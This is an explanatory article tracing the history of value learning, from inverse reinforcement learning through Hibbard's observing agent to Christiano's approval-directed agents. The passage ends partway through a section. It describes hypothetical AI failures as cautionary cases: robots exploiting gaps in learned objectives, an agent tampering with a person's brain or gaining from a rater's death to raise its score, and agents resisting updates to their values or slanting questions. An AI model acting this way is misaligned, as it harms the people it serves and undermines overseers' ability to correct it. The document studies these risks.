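# The learn-then-maximize picture of value learning

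## The two-stage picture and the terms it uses

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which a system learns what people value from data, such as records of what they do, rather than from a formula that programmers write. Early proposals, made roughly between 2000 and the mid-2010s, had two stages. First, a learner would infer a complete objective from the data, meaning a function that scores outcomes the way people would. Then a powerful optimizer would act to get the highest score it could. Researchers turned to learning because they doubted that anyone could write such a function correctly by hand, but they kept the second stage almost unchanged from the hand-written design.

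*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critique of how the field treats preferences, found it still common to assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well and that optimizing this function produces the behaviour people want.

### Utility, reward, policy, optimizer

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, or to each possible history (everything that happens over some stretch of time), with higher numbers for better outcomes or histories. Since nobody knows for certain what an act will lead to, the usual rule is to multiply each outcome's utility by its probability, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest total, called its expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain. Staying dry but carrying an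 umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has a utility of 0, and staying dry with free hands has a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since the walker stays dry and carries it whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the three values are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the ranking stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes no choice, but almost any other adjustment can. Learning a utility function from data therefore requires finding out how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which one people prefer.

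A reward function also assigns scores, but to single states, actions or outputs. Training pushes a reinforcement-learning system, one that learns by trial and error, to increase the total. The sum of the rewards along a history is a utility for that history, which is why writers on the subject switch so freely between the two words. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple form that recurs in this literature, in which the score for a course of action is a weighted sum of how much of each feature of interest it brings about. The paper also points out that the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning defines the best behaviour for a given reward function but doesn't specify where that function comes from. Value learning is one way to obtain it.

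A policy is the rule a system uses to choose what to do in each situation. Today it is usually a neural network. A fixed plan, carried out step by step, is one of the simplest policies.

The last term, optimizer, causes the most trouble. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues reserve it for a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but runs no search, so it is not an optimizer, though the person who designed it was. By this definition, a planning program is an optimizer, and so is a learning algorithm that adjusts a network's internal numbers to raise a score. Researchers still argue about whether the network produced by such training is itself an optimizer.

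### The same formula with a different U

In the hand-written design, programmers write the utility function U themselves and the system follows one instruction:

> choose the policy π for which E[U | π] = Σ P(h | π) · U(h) is highest

Here h runs over the possible histories, and P(h | π) is the probability the system assigns to h if it follows policy π. The purest example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal general agent. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) describes such agents as choosing actions by comparing the expected utility of different policies.

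Value learning replaces U with an estimate, Û, which a learner has fitted to human data:

> choose the policy π for which E[Û | π] = Σ P(h | π) · Û(h) is highest

Only the hat is new. The sum, the probabilities and the instruction to take the highest all stand as they were.

Suppose a household robot must choose between two tidying plans. Plan A tidies 3 rooms and breaks 1 vase. Plan B tidies 2 rooms and breaks nothing. If the programmers defined U as the number of rooms tidied, the robot picks A. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a similar case, in which a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and so will probably knock over a vase in its way. The paper explains that an objective covering one aspect of the environment may implicitly express indifference to the others. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but only if they foresee the problem.

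Suppose a learner watches the household for a few weeks. It sees people walk round the vases and leave a shelf dusty rather than risk breaking one, and it infers the score "rooms tidied, minus 2 per broken vase". This includes the penalty that the programmer forgot. Plan A now scores 3 − 2 = 1 and plan B still scores 2, so the robot picks B. The size of the penalty matters, because with any penalty below 1 the robot would still pick A. If plan A breaks the vase only with probability p, its expected score is 3 − 2p, so the robot goes back to A whenever p is under one half.

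Then add plan C, which tidies 4 rooms, breaks nothing, and shuts the cat outside.

| Plan | Rooms tidied | Vases broken | Cat shut out | Hand-written score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | no | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | no | 2 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 0 | yes | 4 | 4 |

Nobody shut the cat out while the learner was watching, so the learned function has no term for that. Plan C scores 4 and the robot picks it. If the household would count a cat left in the cold as worse than 2 untidied rooms, B was the better plan, but the scores don't show this. The learned function worked well while A and B were the only plans available, and the problem arose only when the planner was good enough to think of C.

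Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, produced a close relative of plan C in simulation. Their method infers a person's preferences from how she left a room. In one room, a vase stands near the path that the person, Alice, would naturally take. Because the vase is intact, the method infers that she took care to avoid it and gives broken vases a negative weight, so the robot goes around it. In another room, the vase is far from any sensible route for Alice but directly in the robot's path. Alice would have left this vase intact whether or not she cared about it, so the method gives broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot breaks the vase.

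Two rival methods that learned no preferences at all, and simply penalized changes to the room or the loss of reachable states, left that vase standing. (The same two could not bring themselves to a useful change elsewhere: when the stated reward did not mention a toy train's battery, only the inferred reward led the robot to replace it.)

The failure also depended on the robot knowing where Alice had started. When Shah and colleagues assumed no particular starting point, the inference included routes on which vases break, which gave the robot something to learn from. The robot had failed because it lacked evidence, and better evidence can fix that kind of failure if somebody knows to look for it.

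Hand-written objectives have the same gap. In the running example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an engineer designs a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and tests it on both. The robot then encounters lava, for which the reward has no sensible value, and drives in. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) generalizes this situation. People care about L attributes of the world, and the robot receives a proxy utility function that includes only some of them. In the household example, L is 3 (rooms, vases, the cat) and the proxy covers 2. In the paper's model a person picks the attributes, but a learner that has only seen rooms and vases produces the same proxy.

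### Separate, finished, maximized

The formula with Û in it makes three commitments about the objective, and later methods differ in which of them they keep.

The objective, Û, is a separate component, so engineers could in principle remove it, read it, and replace it without changing the planner. A robot that had only learned to copy how the household tidies would have no such component, so there would be no score to inspect.

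The objective Û is also finished before the robot uses it, so anything missing from it on the first working day stays missing. If the family's protests over the cat change Û, it is not finished in this sense, however good it already was.

The system then maximizes the learned function without limit. The robot takes the top-scoring plan, however small its lead and however little it resembles anything in the data. A robot that accepted the first plan scoring at least 2 would end up with B or C, depending on which came up first, so dropping unlimited maximization doesn't guarantee a good result. But that robot would stop searching for ever higher scores, and that search is how a strong planner finds the cases the function gets wrong.

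A method can keep a separate reward function for the robot to consult without treating any single version of it as settled. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the version that the engineer wrote as evidence about what she meant. Their robot holds a range of candidate rewards that would all have produced good behaviour on grass and dirt. Some of these penalize lava and some do not, and a cautious planner avoids ground on which the candidates disagree.

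### Two statements of the picture

Rohin Shah, then a researcher at UC Berkeley, gave the clearest statement of this picture in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018). He considers an AI system that contains an explicit utility function and maximizes expected utility. Programmers may write the function, or a learner may fit it to data. Shah does not defend this model but assumes it "by fiat" to see where it leads. He notes that others often justify it by appeal to AIXI, by a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern that derives utility functions from rules of consistent preference, or as an idealization of reinforcement learning.

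Ambitious value learning, in his definition, means learning such a function from human behaviour for the AI to maximize. It is ambitious because it aims to do better than people do. A system that imitates people can at best match them, whereas a system that has the function people imperfectly pursue could pursue it more capably. On the podcast AXRP (2020), the host Daniel Filan summarized the idea as learning a utility function by seeing what humans do, working out what they are trying to do, and trying to do that, and Shah agreed. Filan also said that this requires first figuring out how people go about trying. People make mistakes, so a learner needs some assumption about how their behaviour departs from their values (a human error model) before it can tell a mistake from a preference.

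Shah meant the proposal to answer only what he calls the specification problem, the problem of defining the behaviour we would want, as opposed to computing it. He therefore allows unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including data from putting a person into any simulated environment with fake memories and watching what happens. This lets him set aside the chance that a system uses the function before learning has converged, that new circumstances make the function invalid, or that the system optimizes it badly. The objective is finished and perfectly maximized because he assumes these problems away, but anyone who builds a real system has to deal with them.

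Û is supposed to estimate a person's true utility function, but people contradict themselves, and a reader may doubt that any such function stands behind their choices. One reply in the discussion beneath Shah's post is to rank every possible sequence of actions, take the best, and find a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. Such a function exists as long as the ranking does. A commenter answered that this only moves the difficulty, because the ranking would consist of hard judgement calls, made by a standard that nobody can properly describe. The reply does give Û something to estimate, but it gives a learner no way to tell when the estimate is correct.

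Shah was not recommending any of this. In the same discussion, he said he would later argue that ambitious value learning is difficult and probably the wrong aim. The post belongs to the series *Value Learning*, which, according to the series summary, will also revisit the arguments for utility functions.

Lawrence Chan, who came to the subject as a research intern at Berkeley in 2017, gave a less abstract version in 2026, looking back on his early work. He recalls that in the early to mid 2010s, people thought about roughly the following strategy. They would take a large record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer a reward function that the behaviour would serve. They would treat this function as a representation of human values, then use reinforcement learning to train an AI that maximizes it.

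Chan calls this a very naive sketch, but adds that researchers knew it was naive at the time and were already pointing out its problems. He still thinks it was not an unreasonable guess. The most impressive systems of the day were game players such as AlphaGo, which learned by reinforcement and had no understanding of what people wanted, so any account of human values had to come from somewhere else. His recollection is evidence that people were sketching and criticizing this picture, but not that the field had agreed on it as a plan.

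The sketch also came in two versions. Some people, especially older academics, expected to feed the learned reward into a planner that could maximize any reward. Others expected to train a neural network on it. A planner consults the learned reward every time it chooses, whereas a network is shaped by the reward during training and can then act without it. Chan recalls that people then understood little about how training on one reward might yield a system that optimizes for another. Researchers mostly attributed the differences between the two versions to limited capability and expected them to matter little once systems became capable enough.

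## Proposals that put learning before action, 2000 to 2014

The learning stage of the strategy Chan remembered came from ordinary machine-learning research, which was not about superintelligent systems. Between 2004 and 2014, writers on AI safety added their own proposals, some with full mathematical definitions. Most of these proposals separate learning from maximizing less cleanly than their later reputation suggests.

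### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Given some behaviour, and a model of how actions change the world, they looked for a reward function under which that behaviour would be the best possible. They regarded the reward as the most compact and transferable description of a task. (A robot that copies someone's movements in one kitchen may be useless in another, but "clean plates, none broken" applies in both.)

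Their central condition is short:

> Q(s, a*) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and every other action a

Here a* is the action the demonstrator takes in state s. Q(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a in state s and then behaving as the demonstrator does, with later rewards counting for less. Each Q is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so the conditions are linear inequalities that standard software can solve.

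Far too many rewards satisfy the condition. Even a reward of zero everywhere does, because all behaviour is then equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added tie-breaking rules. They chose the reward under which the demonstrator's actions beat the next-best actions by the widest total margin, and they penalized large rewards to keep the answer simple. The demonstrations provide no evidence for these rules. The condition also assumes that the demonstrator never makes a mistake, which is the simplest model of human error.

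Ng and Russell's algorithms stop once they have a reward. Pieter Abbeel and Ng supplied the other half in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the designers have listed, and then ran a loop:

1. Start with any policy and work out how much of each feature it produces on average.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
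3. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and add it to the list.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no weights give the demonstrator a noticeable lead.

In the household robot example, the features are rooms tidied and vases broken. The person the robot watches tidies 2 rooms and breaks nothing. The robot starts out idle and can learn plan A (3 rooms, 1 broken vase) or plan B (2 rooms, none broken). Idleness differs from the person's behaviour only in rooms, so the first weights reward rooms alone, and training on them produces plan A. The next weights must rank the person's behaviour above both idleness and plan A, and the widest margin comes from counting each broken vase as heavily as 3 tidied rooms. Under those weights plan B scores highest, and it matches the person's behaviour exactly, so the loop ends. The robot now behaves well, but the figure of 3 came from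 the margin rule. Any penalty above 1 room per vase would rank B over A, and the household's own penalty could be 2 or 20.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds with a policy that does about as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standard, provided that standard depends only on the listed features. They didn't claim to recover the true reward. In a driving simulator, they demonstrated several styles, including one that hit as many cars as possible, and the method learned each one.

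This method differs from the two-stage picture in two ways. The learning stage itself involves maximizing, since the learner finds out what is wrong with its current weights by training a policy on them and looking at the result. The loop also stops once the robot performs as well as the person. The method does fit the picture in its use of people, who only contribute demonstrations at the start.

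Stopping once the learner does as well as the person doesn't prevent it from shutting the cat out. If plan C (4 rooms, nothing broken, cat shut outside) is available, the first round of training finds it. The person's 2 rooms lie halfway between idleness and plan C, so no weights on rooms and vases put her ahead of both, and the loop ends. Abbeel and Ng suggested two ways to get a final policy from the list of policies found. One is to mix them so that their average matches the demonstrator, which here means shutting the cat out every second day and doing nothing on the others. The other is for a designer to examine the policies and pick an acceptable one, which puts human judgement back between learning and action.

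### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Demonstrations record what people do with the knowledge and patience they have. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) wanted an AI to serve what people would want if they had more of both. His definition, which *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes in full, describes what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together. It counts only the wishes on which the extrapolation converges.

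The LessWrong reference entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* outlines the procedure. An AI predicts what an idealized version of us would want, repeats the prediction for humanity as a whole, and determines which desires converge. This procedure, called the "initial dynamic", runs first, and whatever it produces then replaces it.

A comment under *What I Think, If Not Why*, which from its context is Yudkowsky's, describes a product broader than the utility function readers often assume. The programmers set the AI to combine the possible reflective equilibria of the whole species, rather than giving it their personal values. These equilibria are the views people might settle into once their principles and their judgements about particular cases agreed. The AI is also set to "output new code" that overwrites the old.

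Nothing governs the AI's conduct until the extrapolation is finished, so on paper, working out the values is very sharply separated from acting on them. It is much less definite that the AI would then maximize anything. The new code could contain a utility function and a planner. If people on reflection would rather run their own affairs, it could just as well contain a system that leaves most decisions to them, or one that keeps consulting them.

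The hard part is the extrapolation. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting well and becoming chief, with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life could end up with every cell off. The scientist wants this because of things he has learned, and nobody could have inferred it from the hunter-gatherer's behavior. If knowledge creates wants as well as informing them, the result of "knowing more" may depend on what people learn and in which order. Yudkowsky's definition allows for this by keeping only the wishes that converge, but it can't guarantee that many of them will.

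To carry out the extrapolation, an AI would also need to predict how human minds would develop under changes that nobody has yet undergone. It would have to be extremely capable before it had any values to guide it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named coherent extrapolated volition as a candidate for the best solution in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014). He said that such candidates may be very difficult to implement, and looked for a less ideal but easier one.

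### A pool of utility functions

Daniel Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that could act while still unsure what it should value. His complaint was about reinforcement learners, whose only goal is to maximize expected reward and which would therefore often work against us. He defined a value learner in their place. In the notation used for the earlier designs, it follows this instruction:

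> choose the policy π for which Σ P(h | π) · [ Σ P(U | h) · U(h) ] is highest

The outer sum runs over possible histories, as before, and the inner sum runs over a pool of candidate utility functions. P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one, given everything that happens in history h. The designers supply the pool and the rule that sets these probabilities, which Dewey calls "an idea of what constitutes evidence about that utility function".

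The history h includes future steps, so the agent behaves quite differently from one that maximizes a fitted Û. It evaluates a plan using the probabilities it would hold after carrying the plan out. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum explanation of Dewey's agent, gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich. The drone does this correctly only if it judges each action by the utility function it will have afterwards.

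Suppose the household robot has two candidate scores. One is the learned score from the earlier example, under which the cat doesn't matter. The other is the same except that it subtracts 3 if the cat is shut out. The robot gives the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4. It can ask the family before acting, and they will answer truthfully.

| Plan | Score if the cat doesn't matter | Score if the cat matters | Expected score |
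|---|---|---|---|
| B (2 rooms, cat inside) | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| C (4 rooms, cat outside) | 4 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Ask, then pick B or C | 4 | 2 | 3.2 |

Asking has the highest score as long as the question lowers the score by less than 0.4 of a room. The instruction to maximize is enough to make the robot ask, without any separate programming, because the answer will change the probabilities. A two-stage robot that had settled on the more likely candidate would score plan C at 4 and asking at 4 minus the reduction from the question, so it would never ask.

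If the family is out and the robot shuts the cat outside anyway, it can still learn from their complaints when they return. If the complaints raise the probability that the cat matters to 0.9, plan C now scores 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, and the robot chooses B the next day. It would have switched at any probability above two thirds. The formula has no date after which the probabilities stop changing, so the agent never stops learning.

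In one sense, the objective of Dewey's agent was finished from the start. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2015) pointed out that the whole inner sum is itself a utility function, V(h). Replacing the inner sum with V turns the instruction into the old hand-written one, with V in place of U. V never changes, so whoever writes the rule for P(U | h) decides at the start how much every later complaint will count. Dewey's agent partly fits the two-stage picture. It has a separate objective and maximizes it without limit, but only the rule for revising its estimate is finished before use, and the estimate can still change.

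An online reading group discussed the proposal in *Superintelligence 21*. One member couldn't see how anyone would implement the probabilities, or why a pool of utility functions drawn up by people should contain an adequate one. Another thought that averaging was the wrong idea. He argued that children who infer what an adult is trying to do go with the most likely goal, whereas an agent that averages might do a little for each of two goals and commit to neither. In the table above, averaging was useful because it made the question worth asking. The objection is stronger where the candidates call for long projects that interfere with each other. Stuart Armstrong (2015) pointed out another risk in *Motivated Value Selection*, which is that an agent whose actions affect its future values will avoid a question or slant it.

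### An agent that may only watch

Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, took the opposite approach. In 2012 he proposed a two-stage architecture in which the learner does not act at all, and he restated it in the book, whose first version appeared in 2014. It is the most complete version of the two-stage picture from these years.

Hibbard started from evidence that people can't write their values down. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm (2012) had surveyed the psychology in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, though they still expected an advanced AI's goals to take the form of a utility function. Hibbard took from them a line of experiments in which men chose the face they preferred from two photographs, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other one. Many of the men readily explained why they had chosen it. Hibbard compared the problem to machine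 translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real usage had outdone rules written by expert linguists. He expected statistical learning to do better with values too.

But learning human values accurately would take a powerful AI, and a powerful AI that doesn't yet have those values is the thing to avoid. Hibbard calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, since ethical AI requires knowledge of human values.

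His way out was to split the system in two. The observing agent does only one thing:

> report the program q for which P(h | q) · φ(q) is highest

Here h is the record of everything observed so far, P(h | q) is the probability that program q would have produced that record, and φ(q) is a prior weight. Hibbard's earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), used a weight that halves with each extra bit of program length, so shorter programs start with more weight. In a toy case from the same paper, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 gives the record 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin gives it 0.125, so on three observations the prior weight would probably decide between them. Hibbard's observing agent would compare programs in this way over a record of human society.

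The observing agent isn't allowed to act, but its model of the world has to cover the effects of an AI's actions, so it needs to observe some. Hibbard therefore adds a great many surrogate agents, each of which talks with a single person in words and pictures. The surrogates never communicate with one another, so none can build up a model of society as a whole, which Hibbard thinks would make an AI dangerous. The observing agent watches these conversations, and also how people interact with each other and their surroundings, for a period that the designers choose. It then hands over its model.

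Hibbard's Proposition 7.1 states that the observing agent will report its model accurately and take no unintended action. The proof is that the agent maximizes only the product above, which depends on the record and the program. The record is already in the past when the agent makes its report, so no report can raise the product. The record may contain enough to predict how people will use the model, but the agent doesn't make such predictions, so it cannot choose a report for its effects.

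The argument holds for a system that does exactly what the equation says. Hibbard grants that nobody could compute these equations exactly with the resources of this universe, and the proof doesn't automatically extend to the approximate search that engineers would build. The surrogates are another weakness. They talk with people throughout the observation period, and Hibbard allows that they may have utility functions of their own. Someone has to make them safe without the learned values, which brings back a milder form of the chicken-and-egg problem.

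### From modelled people to a utility function

Once the observing agent has reported, the designers hold a program that can simulate people. Hibbard doesn't expect anyone to understand its inner workings. He gets values out of it by asking the simulated people questions. For each possible future h, a modelled person d gives a rating u_d(h) between 0 and 1, averaged over the different answers that person might give. Modelled parents or guardians answer for small children. The utility of the future is then the average over all N people:

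> U(h) = (1/N) · Σ u_d(h)

The common scale in effect gives everyone one vote, and someone who rates every future the same has no influence on the outcome. Averaging over many people also reduces the effect of each person's inconsistencies.

Averaging people's ratings can select a future that a minority finds dreadful. Suppose three people rate one future 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The averages are 0.63 and 0.60, so the first future wins. Hibbard considered following the philosopher John Rawls and counting only the lowest rating, which would select the second future. He thought this politically unrealistic, because the AI would then work only for the least contented person. His compromise passes each rating through a curve that rises steeply at the bottom and flattens towards the top before averaging. With a square root, for instance, the two futures score 0.74 and 0.77,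 so the second wins.

The choice of raters mattered more than the arithmetic, because if the people living in a future rate it, an AI can raise the score by changing them. Hibbard gives the example of an agent that performs brain surgery on a man so that he will reward it whether or not it helps him. This was a correction to his own 2001 proposal to train AI on signs of happiness in human faces, voices and body language. He came to see that such a system might alter people to make them look happier.

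In the corrected design, the raters are models of the people as they were when observation ended. They explore a visualization of the future and rate it. The surgery patient's future is therefore rated by his modelled self from before the operation, whom the agent can no longer influence.

Hibbard fixes the list of raters for a similar reason, since otherwise the agent might create new people who are easy to please. Anyone who dies in a future counts as 0. If the person who gave 0.1 in the example died and was dropped from the average, the average would rise from 0.63 to 0.90, and the agent would gain from the death. Counting that person as 0 lowers the average to 0.60 instead. Finishing the objective before use is here a deliberate safeguard against an AI that tampers with the people it serves, though it looked like a weakness when the family's protests over the cat were ignored.

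The acting agent then takes over. It uses the model to predict the results of each possible action, adds up the utility of what follows, discounting later moments, and picks the action with the highest total. The utility function is separate, finished and maximized, so all three features of the two-stage picture are present.

Separating learning from action also let designers inspect a proposed AI before it had any power to act. Hibbard suggested running the AI inside the learned model and letting people tour the result only after the simulation had finished. The simulations were meant to show the kind of future the AI would try to bring about, not to forecast what would happen.

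A few pages after defining the utility function, Hibbard argues that the acting agent must periodically relearn its model and redefine that function, because human values will change and an AI that kept serving our old ones would be a catastrophe. He asks whether we would want our present world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. He had already written in 2012 that an agent that switches from a training objective to a "mature" one should, in many real settings, continue to learn about its environment afterwards.

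Relearning a utility function conflicts with maximizing the current one. Hibbard proves that an ideal agent with unlimited computing power won't choose to rewrite its own utility function, because the change brings no gain when judged by its current function. He therefore made the updates part of the agent's definition, so that they happen whether or not the agent would choose them. But an agent that maximizes its current function may then have a reason to prevent the next update.

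Hibbard's answer, in the next chapter, was to replace the acting agent with what he calls a self-modeling agent, which learns from its own past. For each past action, it scores later events by the values people held just before that action. If part of the gain came from changing people's values, the action scores zero. The agent learns to predict these scores and takes the action with the highest prediction. Because it learns from a record in which values are measured again at every step, this updating becomes part of what it has learned to pursue, and Hibbard argues that this gives it less motive to interfere.

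Later in the book, the author expands the two-stage design to three stages. After the observation stage, the designers force various actions on the new agent, including improvements to itself, self-protection and random choices, so that it learns how each affects its scores. Then they let it choose freely. Learning still comes before action, but it now continues after the agent starts acting.

Hibbard acknowledged that the observation would be very intrusive. The full proposal has eight interlocking parts, and he said that a design this complex is likely to contain errors.

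### The sealed envelope

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought value learning to a much wider audience with a thought experiment that has no stages. Somebody writes a description of a set of values on paper and seals it in an envelope. According to a 2020 summary of the *Superintelligence* chapter, the designers then give an AI of human-level intelligence the final goal "Maximize the realization of the values described in the envelope."

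At first the AI can't know what the paper says. It can form hypotheses, give each a probability based on its prior beliefs and the available evidence, and act on the result. New evidence changes only its estimate of what its final goal requires, not the goal itself. *Superintelligence 21* compares this to wanting to help a friend without knowing what she needs, when it is sensible to follow your best guess while trying to find out more.

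The envelope example is close to Dewey's formula in plain language, with the hidden text in place of the correct U. It also helps show how a value learner differs from a system that tries to maximize a signal. *Superintelligence 21* imagines an owner who keeps calling certain actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might end up with the goal of hearing the word as often as possible. A value learner would treat the word as evidence about the hidden text, and tricking the owner into saying it would only make that evidence less reliable.

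Real designers have no envelope, so they need another way to point at the values, and *Superintelligence 21* lists three from the book. Yudkowsky's proposal points at something people talk about and treats their words as evidence of what they mean. Bostrom's "Hail Mary" has the AI pursue whatever another AI elsewhere in the universe values. The third, from the researcher Paul Christiano, defines the goal as what a particular simulated person would report after being given enormous computing power and the ability to copy himself. A mathematical description identifies him as the simplest system that fits detailed data about a real human.

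In each case, the designers settle the pointer before the AI is used, specifying what it should try to find out but leaving the answer open. The AI then maximizes its best understanding of the goal while it goes on learning. It would wait for a good estimate before acting only if it had an additional rule, such as Hibbard's ban on action during the observing stage.

The reading group also looked at a proposal by Christiano that avoids giving the AI values to pursue. An "approval-directed" agent estimates how highly a particular person would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the highest-rated action. This resembles Hibbard's panel of modelled raters, except that the person rates actions rather than futures. The agent still picks the top score, but it has no function over outcomes that must be completed before it acts. One member of the group saw a single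 advantage, which was that an AI that aims only to please its creator with its next action makes no long-term plans. Christiano pointed out a drawback. In chess, the agent would pick the moves the person would rate highest, whereas an ideal player makes strong moves whether or not an onlooker can see why they are strong.

Kaj Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, described the value learning problem as that of building AI systems "which can first learn human values" and then act according to them. He listed inverse reinforcement learning and attempts to extrapolate humanity's moral development among the suggested approaches, and complained that no proposal had yet satisfactorily defined human values. He cited Dewey for the problem, though Dewey's agent starts acting before it knows what to value and has no point at which it stops learning.

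## What was kept from hand-written utility functions, and the objections of 2014 to 2019

Dewey, Hibbard and Bostrom changed where an AI's values would come from, but they kept much of the design used for hand-written utility functions. Their AI still has an explicit utility function and an optimizer that would maximize any other function equally well. The function, or at least the rule for estimating it, still has to be right before the AI starts work. Programmers still hand-write the rule for interpreting human data, though no longer the values themselves. There was a reason for keeping each of these features, but between 2014 and 2019 a few researchers, chiefly Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, found that the reasons were weaker than they looked.

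### An explicit utility function

The usual reason for giving an AI a utility function is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose preferences obey a few consistency rules chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some function. Someone who breaks the rules may pay to swap A for B, B for C, and C for A, and end up with A again but less money. It seemed to follow that a capable AI would have a utility function whatever its makers did, so they should choose a good one. AIXI was a fully worked example of such an agent.

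The theorem is about choices, though. It doesn't require an agent to contain the function, or the function to cover the far future. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Joar Skalse also points out that several of the theorem's assumptions fail in reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that a standard reward function, which scores each step on its own, can express every reasonable preference.

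In 2014, Christiano proposed an approval-directed agent, which takes the action a person would rate highest on reflection and does not use a utility function over outcomes. In *Abstract approval-direction*, an article on the website Arbital, he compared it with an agent that maximizes a utility function U.

U scores a whole history, while V, the person's rating, covers only the next action, and the person can give it when that action comes up. When the household robot reaches plan C, which shuts the cat outside, it must predict how the family would rate it. The robot may guess wrong if it has never seen them react to anything involving the cat. The family can still mark the action down, regardless of any earlier score.

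Christiano's best argument is that judging an action takes much less knowledge than judging a whole future. To judge a future, someone would have to think through billions of years and worlds as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. Suppose instead that an AI has to pick one of two boxes, only one of which contains a diamond, and its evidence favours box A. A judge must find out where the diamond is to score the outcomes correctly, but needs only the AI's evidence and about as much time to think as the AI has to score the actions. People could judge actions this way now, with help from existing AI systems, and engineers could train on the results.

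The design also commits its makers to fewer choices in advance. A utility maximizer needs a way to represent values, a treatment of infinite quantities and tiny probabilities, and a theory of decision, and it may never correct a mistake in any of them on its own. If an approval-directed agent's working theory implied a repugnant action, the person would rate that action low and the agent wouldn't take it. Likewise, the agent obeys an order to shut down if the person would approve of obeying, even when it expects to be more useful switched on. If the person is apathetic and rates everything superficially, Christiano expected the agent to be lackadaisical, a fault people would soon notice, rather than to aggressively pursue a flawed version of the person's values.

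The drawback, as in the chess example, is that the weaker judge, whether the agent or the person, sets the limit on ability.

Ratings also need the same care as utilities. Christiano imagined an agent deciding whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. The agent believes that the person rating it knows for certain whether the bridge will collapse. If the person rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour 0.01, so the agent drives. One remedy is to rate driving 1 if the bridge is sound and 0 if it isn't, and to rate the detour 0.995 in both cases. The detour then has the higher expected rating, 0.995 to 0.99. The ratings have to reflect how much worse a collapse is than a detour, and this design leaves that to the person doing the rating.

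Within a single choice, a system that seeks high ratings has less incentive to make people generous than it may appear to have. Suppose action X would lead the person to raise every rating by 0.2, but the person would rate action Y 0.1 above X whether or not that happened. The agent takes Y, because Y has the higher expected rating whatever the agent believes. The remaining danger comes from showing the options to a person at all. A strong enough search could find an action whose description alone distorts the reader's judgement, and Christiano noted that some safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker.

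Christiano also addressed the objection that his design only moves the difficulty, since someone still has to say who "the operator" is and what counts as reflection, and build a machine that maximizes V. He accepted this, but replied that a utility maximizer faces the same problems and that a better theory of rational agents would solve none of them. This answers the objection that approval is worse than utility. His case that approval is better depends on the argument about the boxes, which assumes that people with AI assistance can understand what the AI understands. He left open whether they can.

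A 2025 training method called MONA uses this idea. David Lindner, one of its developers, explained it on AXRP. At each step the system receives one reward for how well the task has gone, which is often zero until there is an outcome to judge, and another based on people's judgment of how sensible the action is in the long run. Training pushes it to choose the action with the highest sum of the two at that step. A robot trained this way would get no reward today for the rooms it could tidy tomorrow in an empty house, so it would put the cat out only if people approved.

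### An optimizer that accepts any objective

The second inheritance rests on what Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis was mainly used to argue against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to want good things by itself. If it wouldn't, somebody has to supply the goal, and it becomes natural to picture the machine as complete except for its goal.

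Shah told AXRP that he held this view when he joined Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He reasoned that a superintelligent system would look like an expected utility maximizer, so the only open question was which function it would maximize. The job was to give it the right one, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) was the natural way to get it. By 2020 he no longer agreed with this.

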